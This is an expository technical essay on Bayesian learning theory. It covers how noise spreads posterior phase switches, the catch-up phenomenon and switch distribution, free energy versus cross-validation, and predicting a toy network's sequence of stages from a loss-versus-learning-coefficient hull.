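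The averaged curve is therefore much smoother than the curve for an average sample. Averaging the logistic function over the normal noise gives a 6-gon share that passes 10% at about n = 330 and 90% at about n = 990. This range spans about 660 data points, compared with 244 for a sample without noise.

Chen and colleagues generated 10 data sets at each sample size and averaged the shares of posterior mass. Near the switch, the share in a single data set has a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, so the average of ten has a standard error of about 13 points. The average therefore locates the switch only roughly, and its slope reflects variation between data sets more than the width of any one transition.

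The log odds also do not follow the smooth curve as a single data set grows. Over 100 new data points near n = 601, they rise by 1.8 nats on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 nats. The 6-gon can therefore gain the larger share of the posterior mass, lose it and gain it again.

### When the noise shrinks with the loss difference

How the noise behaves at larger critical sample sizes depends on whether the two phases' predictions become more alike as ΔL gets smaller. Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance requires that they do. Applied to the best points of the two phases, with C as its constant, the condition gives

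σ² ≤ C·ΔL.

At the switch, n_cr·ΔL equals Δλ·log n_cr + Δc, so the noise σ√n_cr is at most √(C·(Δλ·log n_cr + Δc)). This bound grows like √log n_cr, more slowly than the complexity penalty Δλ·log n_cr, so the spread of the switch shrinks relative to n_cr, but only like 1/√log n_cr.

The ratio σ²/ΔL is often close to 2. If the complex phase matches the truth and the simple phase gives each data point a probability that is off by a small relative error r, the variance of the log ratio is about the average of r², and its mean is about half that. For the coin, the ratio is 1.96. When the complex phase is close to the truth, we can therefore estimate the spread from ΔL alone, as σ ≈ √(2ΔL).

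The spread shrinks slowly relative to n_cr as n_cr grows. A coin that lands heads 51% of the time has ΔL = 0.0002 and an average switch at about 21,300 tosses, roughly 300 times as many as the first coin. The spread formula gives about 16,500 tosses, which is 78% of n_cr, compared with 178% for the first coin.

Katakami, Kashiwamura and colleagues (2024), in *Mesoscopic Bayesian Inference by Solvable Models*, derived the whole distribution of the free energy difference in a case where the condition holds. They compare two straight-line models, y = ax and y = ax + b, with normal noise of known variance s². When the inputs average zero, the free energy difference depends on the data only through b̂, the estimate of b. For large N, ignoring the edges of the prior, the log odds of the larger model are N·b̂²/(2s²) minus ½·log N and a constant, where N is the number of data points. The squared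 estimate makes the distribution lopsided, as it was for the coin. In this model σ² is exactly 2ΔL.

They drew 100,000 samples of the free energy difference at each of N = 5, 100 and 1,000. When the true b and the noise variance were both 1, the smaller model often had the lower free energy at N = 5, although it was wrong. Such errors were negligible at N = 100 and N = 1,000.

When the true b was 0, errors became rarer with more data but still occurred at N = 1,000. In that case the two models make the same predictions at their best points, so ΔL and σ are both zero and there is no noise of order √n. The remaining noise comes from fitting b to the sample and stays the same size however much data we add. The penalty that has to overcome it grows by only 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in N, so a switch from a complex phase to a simpler one with equal loss is slow.

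### When the phases stay distinct

Two phases can have nearly the same loss and still make different predictions, each being wrong in its own way. Then σ does not shrink with ΔL. The next table keeps the polygons' σ of 0.172 and Δλ of 1.5, sets Δc to zero, and reduces the loss difference:

| ΔL | n_cr | Penalty Δλ·log n_cr (nats) | Noise σ√n_cr (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02055 | 445 | 9.1 | 3.6 |
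| 0.002055 | 6,400 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.0002055 | 82,600 | 17.0 | 49 |

In the last row, the noise at the predicted switch is nearly three times the penalty. By the normal formula, the complex phase has more posterior mass than the simple one in 25% of data sets at n = 10,000 and less in 14% at n = 1,000,000. The sample size at which the posterior settles on the better phase depends on when n·ΔL exceeds σ√n, and hardly on the learning coefficients. This happens at about n = σ²/ΔL², which is about 700,000 here.

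Comparing σ²/ΔL² with n_cr gives a simple check on a predicted critical sample size. If σ²/ΔL² is far below n_cr, the complexity penalty mostly determines when the posterior switches. If it is far above, the calculated n_cr describes an average that few data sets follow. For the polygons, σ²/ΔL² is 70 and n_cr is 601, so the penalty matters more than the noise. For the 60% coin, the two values are much closer, at 97 and 72.

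At an exact tie between parameters that make different predictions, the condition fails outright, because the average log ratio between them is zero but the average squared log ratio is not. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, derived the average free energy in this case:

n·L(w₀) − μ√n + λ̂·log n − (m̂ − 1)·log log n + O(1).

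The new term arises because the posterior concentrates on whichever of the tied optima fits the sample best. In a given sample, some optima fit better than expected and others worse, by amounts of order √n. So μ is the expected value of the largest of several normal variables with mean zero. With two optima, μ = σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, where σ² is the variance per point of the log ratio between them. The coefficient λ̂ is an average of the learning coefficients at the tied optima, weighted by how often each one fits best.

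Nagayasu and Watanabe's example is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and falls back to 0. The model is a single sigmoid, an S-shaped function that can rise or fall but not both. It fits either slope equally well, so it has two best parameters, which make different predictions. The prior printed in the paper excludes one of them, probably by mistake. They calculated the average free energy at sample sizes from 100 to 600, using between 10,000 and 60,000 simulated data sets. The difference between simulation and formula stayed about the same across these sample sizes, as it should if only a constant is missing. With their noise level, μ is about 1.8, so at n = 600 the new term is about 43 nats, compared with 6.4 for λ̂·log n.

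The 5-gon phase contains a similar tie. Its network can ignore any one of the six inputs, giving six versions with equal expected loss but different predictions. Chen and colleagues assume relatively finite variance within each region, but their region for the 5-gon contains all six versions. In a given data set, the best version ignores the input that happened to appear least often or most weakly. The 6-gon has no such tie, since its error on an example depends only on the strength of the active input.

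We can estimate the effect from the same closed-form errors. For six equally good versions, μ is 0.225, so at n = 601 the best version fits about 5.5 nats better than the average one. Counting the six versions as equal copies would add only log 6, or 1.8 nats, to the phase's log posterior mass. When we include the contributions of the other versions, choosing the best one adds about 4 nats more than counting copies does. This would delay the average switch by roughly 250 to 280 data points, depending on what else we include in Δc. That correction is larger than most of the constants discussed so far. The spread remains about 200 data points, because choosing the best version makes the 5-gon's fit less variable but also makes the log odds rise more slowly.

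### Overconfident model probabilities

Statisticians encountered the same problem when comparing separate models, which correspond to phases. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) tried to explain why Bayesian analyses of evolutionary trees often give one tree a probability near 100%, even when different analyses support different trees.

How the posterior divides between two equally good models depends on whether they make the same predictions at their best parameters. If they do, one model's posterior share either settles on a fixed value or varies between data sets without becoming extreme in all of them. An example is using measurements from an unbiased balance to compare a model with negative bias to one with positive bias. Both models can come arbitrarily close to zero bias. If the assumed measurement noise is correct, the posterior share in large samples is equally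 likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the models' predictions differ at their best parameters, the share tends to 0 in half of the data sets and to 1 in the other half.

Yang and Zhu illustrate the second case with a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. Yet after 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is between 1% and 99% in only 27% of data sets. After 1,000,000 tosses, this is true of fewer than 1%.

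If one hypothesis is slightly better, the posterior eventually concentrates on it, but at smaller sample sizes it can concentrate on the worse one. Replacing 40% by 42% makes the first hypothesis the better one. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still has more than 99% of the posterior in 14.8% of data sets. Yang and Zhu find that this happens in over 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. The normal formula gives the same results. Here ΔL = 0.0074 and σ = 0.364, so σ²/ΔL² is about 2,400 tosses. Neither hypothesis has a free parameter, so there is no complexity penalty and the whole effect comes from noise.

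They also simulated genetic sequences from a known tree and analysed them with a slightly wrong model of evolution. The posterior gave a wrong tree more than 99% probability in 3.8% of data sets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6% of those with 10,000 sites. More data made confident errors more common over this range, although the posterior must concentrate on the true tree once there is enough data.

Yang and Zhu discuss one possible response, that the posterior is behaving correctly and the user is at fault for leaving out the true model. They reply that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is still undesirable in a method of inference. This dispute matters little for predicting a phase switch, because the posterior will polarize regardless of who is right. The prediction therefore has to be a probability over data sets.

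*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) calculates the exact variance of the log odds for two linear regression models with known noise, which is the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the squared distance between the two models' best predictions, added up over the data points, so it normally grows with n and corresponds to nσ². The second depends on the number of degrees of freedom that the models don't share, and it stays bounded as data accumulate. Both terms increase if the models assume less noise than the data contain. The formula depends on the distance between the models rather than the distance of either model from the truth, but models that are both far from the truth have more room to differ.

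They also checked two published analyses by the bootstrap, drawing new data sets of the same size from the original data with replacement. One analysis compared nine versions of a model of the US economy and gave one of them 99% of the posterior. Across 1,000 resampled data sets, some version exceeded 99% in only 35% of cases, and five different versions did so at least once. In the other analysis, a study of speech processing in the brain, the original posterior put nearly all its probability on sound entering the network of regions at one particular place. A noticeable share of the resampled data sets conclusively supported a different place. The same procedure can estimate the spread of a phase switch from a single data set, if we have enough computing power to sample the posterior many times.

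More data can correct for a poor prior, but they do not fix this problem. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), a review, notes that the influence of the prior decreases with sample size, while the effect of a wrong model generally remains. The prior adds a constant to the log odds. Two distinct phases add noise that grows like √n, and only a difference in loss between them can outgrow it.

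Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, proved a general version of this result. They let the loss difference shrink as the sample grows, so that the mean and standard deviation of the log likelihood ratio stay comparable. The posterior share of a model then tends to 0 or 1, and the probability that it tends to 1 is Φ(mean / standard deviation). This agrees with the normal formula once n is large enough for the log n term and the constant to be negligible compared with √n. As a single data set grows, the share of one model may keep moving between values near 0 and near 1.

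Huggins and Miller's remedy is to average the posterior over many bootstrap data sets, typically about 100. When two models tie exactly, each model's averaged share of the posterior mass is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the resampled data sets are as large as the original, which has size N. The share tends to one half if they are suitably smaller, and Huggins and Miller recommend a default size of N^0.95. When one of the models is correct, the averaged posterior is slightly too cautious.

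Averaging in this way also raises the critical sample size, because each of the averaged posteriors uses only N^0.95 data points. A switch that would normally occur at 601 data points would occur at about N = 840.

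## Predicting the fall in generalization error and its delay

When the posterior moves to a more accurate phase, the model's predictions improve. The size and timing of the improvement follow from the free energies, because a free energy is a running total of prediction losses.

### From free energy to the learning curve

To predict the next data point, a Bayesian averages the model's probabilities over the posterior. The result is a ratio of two marginal likelihoods:

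p(x_(n+1) | x₁, …, x_n) = Z_(n+1) / Z_n.

For a coin of unknown bias that has shown k heads in n tosses, this ratio gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the loss on the next point is F_(n+1) − F_n. Averaging over data sets then gives an identity from Watanabe's 2022 review:

E[G_n] = E[F_(n+1)] − E[F_n].

Here G_n is the Bayes generalization error, the expected log loss on a new point when we predict with the whole posterior. A plot of G_n against n is a learning curve. (Some of Watanabe's papers subtract the entropy of the data source, so that perfect prediction scores zero. This changes nothing when we compare phases.)

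Within a single phase the average free energy is about nL + λ log n + c, and its growth per data point is

G_n ≈ L + λ/n.

The first term is the loss of the phase's best parameter, and the second is the extra loss from not yet knowing that parameter exactly. The second term doesn't follow from the free energy formula alone, because the formula's bounded remainder could still change by more than λ/n from one sample size to the next. Watanabe gives that term as a separate result under the same conditions. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the exact average excess loss after 72 tosses is 0.0067 nats, and λ/n is 0.0069.

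Adding up λ/n over the first n data points gives about λ log n, so the complexity penalty in the free energy equals the area between the learning curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same area to measure the description length of a trained network. Each loss is the code length needed to send one label to a receiver who has trained the same network on all the earlier labels. The constant c is the part of the area that the λ/n formula leaves out, and most of it comes from the first few predictions.

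### The drop at the switch

With two phases, the total free energy is close to the smaller of F_α and F_β. It follows the simple phase's curve up to n_cr and the complex phase's curve from there on. The curves cross at an angle, so the total has a kink at n_cr. The generalization error is the slope of this total, and at the kink it falls by

ΔL − Δλ/n_cr.

Generalization error drops by less than ΔL, the difference in loss between the two phases, because the complex phase has the larger λ/n term. If Δc = 0, the crossing equation gives Δλ/n_cr = ΔL/log n_cr, so the drop is ΔL·(1 − 1/log n_cr). This is 86% of ΔL at n_cr = 1,000 and 93% at n_cr = 1,000,000.

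For the switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at n = 601, the error falls from 0.0687 + 7/601 = 0.0804 to 0.0482 + 8.5/601 = 0.0623. The drop of 0.018 is 88% of ΔL. (These errors leave out the normalizing constant of the probability density, which is the same for both polygons.)

Physicists call a transition first-order when the first derivative of the free energy jumps. Boiling is an example, since water absorbs a fixed amount of heat per gram while its temperature stays the same. In a second-order transition, the first derivative is continuous but its slope jumps. A switch between two phases of the posterior is first-order, and the derivative that jumps is G_n.

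At finite n, the error falls gradually across the transition window instead of jumping, because the exact total free energy, −log(exp(−F_α) + exp(−F_β)), is smooth. This total is never more than log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats below the smaller of the two free energies. The window's width is inversely proportional to the size of the drop, so larger drops take fewer samples.

The next table follows the average sample through the switch. The last column weights the two errors by each polygon's share of the posterior.

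| n | Error of the 5-gon | Error of the 6-gon | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.086 | 0.069 | 0.086 |
| 500 | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.080 |
| 600 | 0.080 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| 700 | 0.079 | 0.060 | 0.063 |
| 800 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

The actual error is somewhat lower than the weighted average of the two phases' errors. A divided posterior predicts with a weighted average of the phases' probabilities. Because the logarithm is concave, the loss of this averaged prediction is never more than the average of the losses. The gain is approximately half the product of the two shares times the mean squared log ratio between the phases' predictions. For the polygons, the mean squared log ratio is 0.030, so with equal shares the gain is 0.0037, about a fifth of the drop.

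Averaged over data sets at n = 601, the gain is only about 0.0013, because few data sets divide the posterior evenly. The averaged learning curve also falls as gradually as the averaged share rises, over about 660 data points instead of 244, so the predicted drop should appear as a slope in an average over many runs.

### Why the switch comes late

The complex phase predicts better than the simple one as soon as L_β + λ_β/n is less than L_α + λ_α/n. This happens at

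n* = Δλ/ΔL.

If the posterior switched at n*, where the two phases' learning curves cross, the combined curve would bend but the generalization error would not drop suddenly. The sudden drop occurs because the posterior switches later, when the complex phase has been the better predictor for some time.

The delay arises because posterior mass depends on the free energy, which adds up all the losses since the first data point. While n is below n*, the simple phase predicts better and builds up a lead. After n* the complex phase starts to win this lead back, and at n_cr it has recovered all of it. Dividing the crossing equation by Δλ gives the length of the delay as a ratio:

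n_cr / n* = log n_cr + Δc/Δλ.

The constant Δc affects n_cr but not n*. It reflects how well the two phases predicted early on, and those predictions do not affect which phase predicts better now. A prior unfavourable to the complex phase can therefore greatly delay the switch without changing the sample size at which that phase becomes the better predictor.

The lead is the free energy gap, so it peaks at n* with the value already given, Δλ·(log n* − 1) + Δc. That peak is also the total loss that we could have saved by changing phases at n* instead of n_cr. Four examples give an idea of the sizes:

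| Example | n* | n_cr | Ratio | Largest lead (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with 60% heads | 25 | 72 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Normal variable with mean 0.1 | 100 | 529 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Coin with 51% heads | 2,500 | 21,300 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| 5-gon to 6-gon | 73 | 601 | 8.2 | 7.7 |

The second row comes from an example in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2011) that shows the delay in its simplest form. The data are normal with variance 1. One model fixes the mean at zero, and the other estimates it. If the true mean is μ, estimating it from n points has an expected squared error of 1/n, while assuming zero has a squared error of μ² at every n. With μ = 0.1, estimating is more accurate on average once n exceeds 100.

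If the prior on the mean is a standard normal distribution, an exact calculation shows that the second model starts to predict better at about n = 98 and that the average free energies cross at about n = 529. For the more than 400 data points in between, the posterior on average favours a mean of zero even though the second model already predicts better.

The value of 73 for the polygons is much less reliable. At that sample size each of the six inputs has appeared only about 12 times, and the λ/n term of the 6-gon, 0.116, is more than twice its loss. Chen and colleagues doubt the free energy formula below about n = 400, where their posterior samples become hard to classify. The 6-gon probably does predict better well before n = 601, though how long before is unclear. At n = 414 its predicted error is down to 0.0687, which the 5-gon can't improve on with any amount of data.

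### The catch-up phenomenon

Statisticians know this delay from comparisons between separate models. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij named it the catch-up phenomenon in the 2008 version of their paper. They used two Markov chains to predict the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The first-order chain used the previous character to predict the next, and the second-order chain used the previous two. Both started from a uniform prior over transition probabilities.

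The first-order chain predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters, by which point its total loss was about 40,000 bits lower (a bit is 0.69 nats). The second-order chain then predicted better by an average of 0.19 bits per character over the next 210,000 characters, so its total loss didn't fall below the first-order chain's until about 310,000 characters. Throughout those 210,000 characters, a Bayesian who averaged over both models would have predicted almost exactly like the first-order chain, although it was the worse predictor, because the posterior odds are exponential in the difference between the total losses.

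In the 2012 journal version, van Erven and colleagues used *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* instead. The first-order chain led by 7,200 bits after 26,000 characters, and the second-order chain caught up near 58,000.

The two ratios of n_cr to n* are 3.1 and 2.2. The logarithms of the critical sample sizes are 12.6 and 11.0, so the formula fits only if Δc/Δλ is about −9 in both cases. Constants this large mean that the formula is outside its range. *Alice* uses 84 different symbols, so the second-order chain has 84² = 7,056 contexts with 83 free probabilities each, or 585,648 parameters. The first-order chain has 6,972. Taking half the difference as Δλ gives a penalty Δλ·log n of 3.2 million nats at the point where the second-order chain caught up. Giving every symbol the same probability would encode all 58,000 characters in only 257,000 nats, so the constant must cancel nearly all of the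 penalty.

This is because the λ log n law applies to each context only after it has occurred many times. Many pairs of characters are rare in English, and some never occur and so add nothing to the loss. If a pair has appeared ten times, followed by the same letter each time, the second-order chain still gives that letter a probability of only 11/94, or 12%, the next time the pair appears. Such pairs keep adding a large amount to the loss at every appearance, and new ones keep turning up. The total loss due to learning then grows faster than log n, and the lead grows for longer before it starts to shrink.

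For example, if the complexity penalty grew like √n, the complex model would catch up at exactly four times n*, whatever the loss difference. The factor of log n in the delay arises when all the phases' parameters have had enough data to be in their asymptotic range.

Neural networks trained in the ordinary way, without a posterior, show the same effect. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how well networks compress image labels when they predict new labels after training on the earlier ones. On CIFAR10, a VGG-type convolutional network predicted new labels better than uniform guessing after about 1,000 images, but its total loss fell below that of uniform guessing only after about 5,000.

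### The switch distribution

A forecaster who knew n* could use the simple model up to that point and the complex one afterwards. Van Erven and colleagues built a method called the switch distribution that comes close to this without knowing n*.

1. Each model supplies a prediction for every data point, based on all the data before it. A model goes on learning while another one is in use.
2. A schedule lists which model to use and when to change, for example the first-order chain up to character 100,000 and the second-order chain after that. Each schedule is a complete forecasting method with its own total loss.
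3. The schedules receive prior probabilities. The number of segments follows a geometric distribution, and a change at time t has a probability of, for instance, 1/(t(t+1)).
4. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the schedules, and the forecast is the average of their predictions.

Ordinary Bayesian model averaging is the special case in which only schedules without changes have positive probability, so it assumes that one model is best at all sample sizes.

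There are far too many schedules to list, but we can track them with two weights per model. One weight is for the schedules that may still change models, and the other is for those that have made their last change. At each data point, we multiply every weight by the probability that its model gave to the new observation. We then take a small fraction of the first kind of weight, such as 1/n, and redistribute it among all the models. The computing time is proportional to the number of data points times the number of models.

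The method's flexibility adds to its total log loss by an amount that depends on the prior probability of the schedule it ends up using. With the example prior, which gives an even chance of each further segment and similar probabilities for the choice of models, one change at character 100,000 adds about 39 bits but saves about 40,000 on *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. In the polygon example, a change at n = 73 would add 12.5 nats under the same prior, more than the 7.7 nats lost to the delay. Counting all the schedules with nearby change points together makes the two amounts roughly equal. The delay in that example is long, but removing it would gain little because only three directions separate the phases.

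van Erven and colleagues prove several things about the method. Its total loss is never more than a constant above that of Bayesian model averaging. It is also consistent, meaning that if one of the models is true, the probability of using that model tends to 1 (under mild conditions). And compared with an ideal forecaster who knows the true source and changes models m times, its extra expected loss is at most of order m·log n, as long as the number of candidate models grows no faster than a power of n.

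The last result matters most when the best model keeps changing. Suppose we estimate a smooth density on the interval from 0 to 1 with a histogram. The more data we have, the more bins we should use. The best achievable total excess loss, in the worst case over such densities, grows like n^(1/3), and the switch distribution matches this rate up to a constant factor. Bayesian model averaging appears to be slower by a factor of (log n)^(2/3). Van Erven and colleagues attribute the difference to the catch-up phenomenon, which recurs each time the histogram needs more bins. They have not proved that ordinary averaging is slower, but an earlier theorem and their simulations suggest that it is.

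In the journal version, van Erven and colleagues strengthen the result by showing that the ratio of the switch distribution's total excess loss to that of any model selection method tends to 1 in the worst case. This requires a problem hard enough that the best achievable total excess loss grows faster than (log n)², and a larger set of forecasting methods to switch between. The larger set multiplies the computing time by n.

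These results concern total loss. For the loss at a single sample size, Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that a consistent method must sometimes predict slightly worse than the best possible rate, even if it averages over models. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) reviews this result. In *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, van der Pas and Grünwald prove that the switch distribution comes within a factor of order log log n of the best possible rate for two nested models from the exponential family, a class that includes the normal and coin-tossing models.

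Blier, Wolinski and Ollivier (2018) also use the method inside neural networks in *Learning with Random Learning Rates*. They train several copies of a network's last layer at different learning rates and weight the copies by the switch distribution, because it responds quickly when a different copy becomes the best.

### Whether a Bayesian should expect the delay

A Bayesian who believes the prior must consider a long catch-up very unlikely. van Erven and colleagues derive this from a general inequality. If the data come from a distribution P, the probability that another distribution Q predicts them better by k bits or more in total is at most 2^(−k). This holds because the expected value of the ratio Q/P under P is at most 1, so the ratio reaches 2^k with probability at most 2^(−k).

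Let P be the Bayesian average over the two Markov chains and Q the switch distribution. Under P, the probability of the result on *The Picture of Dorian Gray* is at most 2^(−40,000).

The coin example shows why such probabilities are small. When the coin lands heads 51% of the time, the fair-coin hypothesis's lead grows to 2.7 nats before it starts to shrink. By the same inequality, the Bayesian average assigns such a result a probability of at most about 7%. The delay is long only if the probability of heads is very close to one half, and a uniform prior puts only 2% of its mass between 49% and 51%. In general, a small ΔL means the truth is close to the simple phase, which is unlikely in advance under a prior that spreads its mass widely over the complex phase.

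Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that a long catch-up is the fault of the model ("garbage in, garbage out"), and that one should find better models and priors instead of a new way to combine the old ones. Van Erven and colleagues agree that better models are worth having, but they hold that a correct prior may be impossible to obtain and that people must often make the best of models they know to be wrong.

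Their reply is especially strong for neural networks, because the prior on the weights is usually a normal distribution chosen for convenience, and hardly anyone believes that it describes which functions occur in the world. For the polygons, the lead of 7.7 nats corresponds to a prior probability of less than 1 in 1,000, but this low probability is no reason to doubt the predicted delay.

### Free energy or cross-validation

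The free energy is the right quantity for predicting where the posterior's mass will be, but it can be the wrong one for choosing the phase that best predicts the next data point, at all sample sizes between n* and n_cr. Watanabe notes more generally that the model and prior with the lowest free energy differ from those with the lowest generalization error.

Leave-one-out cross-validation estimates the generalization error by predicting each data point from the others and averaging the losses. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, notes that the expected result is exactly the average generalization error at sample size n − 1. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) avoids refitting the model for each point. It adds the posterior variance of log p(x_i|w), averaged over the training points, to the average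 training loss. Watanabe proves that the two criteria agree for large n in both regular and singular models, under much the same conditions as the free energy formula.

Applied to each phase separately, either criterion would on average begin to favour the complex phase at n*, whereas the free energy does so only at n_cr. For the polygons, we can estimate how often each method would choose the 6-gon by using the same normal approximation as for the posterior mass and ignoring the tie between the six versions of the 5-gon. At n = 200, cross-validation would choose it in about 86% of data sets and the free energy in fewer than 1%. At n = 400, the figures are about 97% and 15%. The expected difference between the two phases is zero at n*, so cross-validation would choose the 6-gon in only about half of data sets near that point.

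Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, show exactly how the two criteria relate. Suppose we hold out p points instead of one, predict them from the remaining n − p, and average over all the ways to choose them. Averaging these results over every p from 1 to n gives the log marginal likelihood, up to a factor of n. So half of the weight falls on predictions from less than half of the data, and some falls on predictions from no data, which depend only on the prior. This makes the marginal likelihood sensitive to the prior even when the current predictions are not.

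Fong and Holmes suggest using some of the data only for training before starting to count the losses. In the polygon example, the formula predicts that if the first 50 points were used this way, the 6-gon would take the lead at about n = 102 instead of 601. The constant Δc cancels in this comparison. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) similarly finds that the ordinary marginal likelihood is only loosely related to which trained model generalizes best, and that a version conditioned on part of the data tracks generalization better over a range of data set sizes.

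When Blier and Ollivier selected networks by a variational estimate of the free energy, the estimate favoured smaller networks than cross-validation would have chosen. On CIFAR10, the selected network classified 66.5% of test images correctly, against 93.3% for the network that compressed the labels best when predicting them in sequence. Part of this gap may come from the approximation, because a variational estimate is only an upper bound on the free energy and can be loose in large networks.

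When two phases fit equally well, more data do not make cross-validation any more reliable at choosing between them. The difference in their generalization errors is Δλ/n, and the noise in the cross-validation estimate shrinks at the same rate. In regular models, leave-one-out cross-validation behaves for large n like Akaike's information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of one nat per parameter. AIC keeps a single superfluous parameter in about 16% of data sets, however large they are. The free energy's penalty for that parameter is ½·log n, so minimizing the free energy almost always drops the parameter once n is large enough. Van Erven and colleagues point out that this matters to a scientist who wants to know whether a variable has any effect.

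Near a switch, exact cross-validation is safer than WAIC for estimating the error of the whole posterior. Watanabe's proof assumes that all the best parameters make the same predictions, but a posterior divided between two phases contains parameters that make different predictions. The variance in WAIC then includes a term equal to the product of the two phases' shares of the posterior times σ², the variance of the log ratio between their predictions. This term depends on the shares and does not shrink like 1/n. For the polygons, it is 0.0074 when the shares are equal. The leave-one-out average remains an unbiased estimate of the error at n − 1, but computing it exactly requires sampling the posterior again for every point left out.

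## Predicting the full sequence of stages

A network usually has many phases. Solving the crossing equation for every pair of phases would mostly give switches that don't matter, because they are between phases that hold hardly any posterior mass. If we ignore the constants at first, a simple geometric construction shows which phases ever dominate and in what order.

### One line for each phase

Dividing every free energy by log n doesn't change which one is lowest. With t = n/log n, each phase becomes a straight line:

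F_α / log n ≈ L_α·t + λ_α.

Each phase has a line whose slope is its loss and whose intercept is its learning coefficient λ. The dominant phase at each t is the one with the lowest line. Since t increases with n above n = e, reading the lowest line from left to right gives the dominant phases in order of sample size. When one line drops below another as t increases, it must have the smaller slope and the larger intercept, so loss falls and λ rises at every switch.

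We can also plot each phase as a point, with λ on the horizontal axis and L on the vertical axis. All points with the same value of λ + tL lie on a line of slope −1/t. To find the dominant phase, we slide such a line up from the lower left until it first touches a point. When t is small, the line is steep and touches the leftmost point. As t increases, the line flattens and rolls around the underside of the set of points. It touches only the corners of the lower convex hull, the shape that a string would take if we pulled it tight beneath the points. The posterior switches when the rolling line lies along an edge of the hull, which happens when

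ΔL/Δλ = log n / n.

In practice, we can find the whole sequence without drawing anything:

1. Start with the phase that has the smallest λ. If several tie, take the one with the lowest loss.
2. For every phase with lower loss, calculate ΔL/Δλ relative to the current phase. The phase with the largest ratio comes next.
3. Solve n/log n = Δλ/ΔL for the critical sample size.
4. Repeat from the new phase until none has lower loss.

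The posterior therefore moves to the phase that reduces loss the most per unit of added complexity, and this ratio shrinks with each switch. Chen and colleagues derive the same inequality for two consecutive switches with equal constants. Their condition applies to any chain of switches, including local ones between phases with little posterior mass. The phases in the chain dominate the posterior only if no other phase lies below the chain.

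### Phases that never dominate

The posterior can skip a phase for two reasons. Another phase may have the same or smaller λ and a lower loss. Or, on a plot of loss against λ, the phase may lie above the line joining two others, in which case it would overtake the simpler of the two only after the more complex one already had.

The 5⁺-gon in the six-input toy model is an example of the first case. It has the same λ as the 6-gon but a higher loss. Because of the prior terms, it is ahead of the 6-gon below n = 202, but at that sample size the plain 5-gon is 6.6 nats ahead of the 5⁺-gon. The 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon only near n = 1,590, when the 6-gon is about 19 nats ahead of both.

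The five-input model has an example of the second case. The 4⁺-gon has a loss of 0.05667, between the 4-gon's 0.06667 and the 5-gon's 0.01583. Its λ is uncertain for the same reason as the 4-gon's, but each value that Chen and colleagues list for it is 1 higher than the matching value for the 4-gon. Moving from the 4-gon to the 4⁺-gon therefore lowers the loss by 0.010 nats for each unit of λ added, while moving directly to the 5-gon lowers it by at least 0.017. The 4⁺-gon overtakes the 4-gon at n = 647, but by then the 5-gon is more than 10 nats ahead of both, so the posterior skips the 4⁺-gon.

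For the six-input model, Chen and colleagues catalogue 18 families of solutions and estimate λ for each. Most are variants of the 4-gon. A large negative bias can switch off any of its four represented inputs, adding 1/18 to the loss, and a small positive bias on an ignored input subtracts 1/144. None of the variants with positive biases is a corner of the hull. The table shows the others, using estimated λ and equal constants throughout. The last two columns give the generalization error just before and after each switch.

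| Inputs represented | Loss | Estimated λ | Dominates from n | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0 | start | | |
| 1 | 0.278 | 1.0 | never | | |
| 2 | 0.222 | 1.7 | 63 | 0.333 | 0.249 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 3.0 | 110 | 0.238 | 0.194 |
| 4 (4-gon) | 0.111 | 5.3 | 225 | 0.180 | 0.135 |
| 5 (5-gon) | 0.069 | 7.7 | 330 | 0.127 | 0.092 |
| 6 (6-gon) | 0.048 | 9.0 | 383 | 0.089 | 0.072 |

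All these sample sizes are below 400, where the free energy formula is doubtful for this model, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a forecast of the posterior. Even the list of stages is sensitive to the estimate of λ. If we replace the 5-gon's estimated λ with its exact value of 7, the 4-gon lies slightly above the line from the three-input solution to the 5-gon and drops out of the sequence.

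### How constants change the order

Including the constants adds c_α/log n to the intercept of each line, which moves each point in the plot to the right by that amount. A constant of one nat moves a point by 0.22 at n = 100 and by 0.07 at n = 1,000,000. The points move back towards their original positions as n grows, so the constants affect early switches the most.

Any part of the constants that is proportional to λ leaves the order unchanged. For example, the factor of 2π in the Gaussian formula contributes −λ·log 2π to each constant, which has the same effect as replacing log n by log(n/2π) in every free energy. The switches happen at smaller n, but the corners of the hull stay the same.

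Changing the constants can reorder switches that are close together or remove a stage. We can check how secure a stage is by finding the n at which the phases before and after it have equal mass, and calculating how far ahead the middle phase is there. In the table, the 4-gon and the 6-gon tie at n = 347, where the 5-gon is only 0.6 nats ahead of them. A slightly larger constant for the 5-gon would make the posterior go straight from the 4-gon to the 6-gon.

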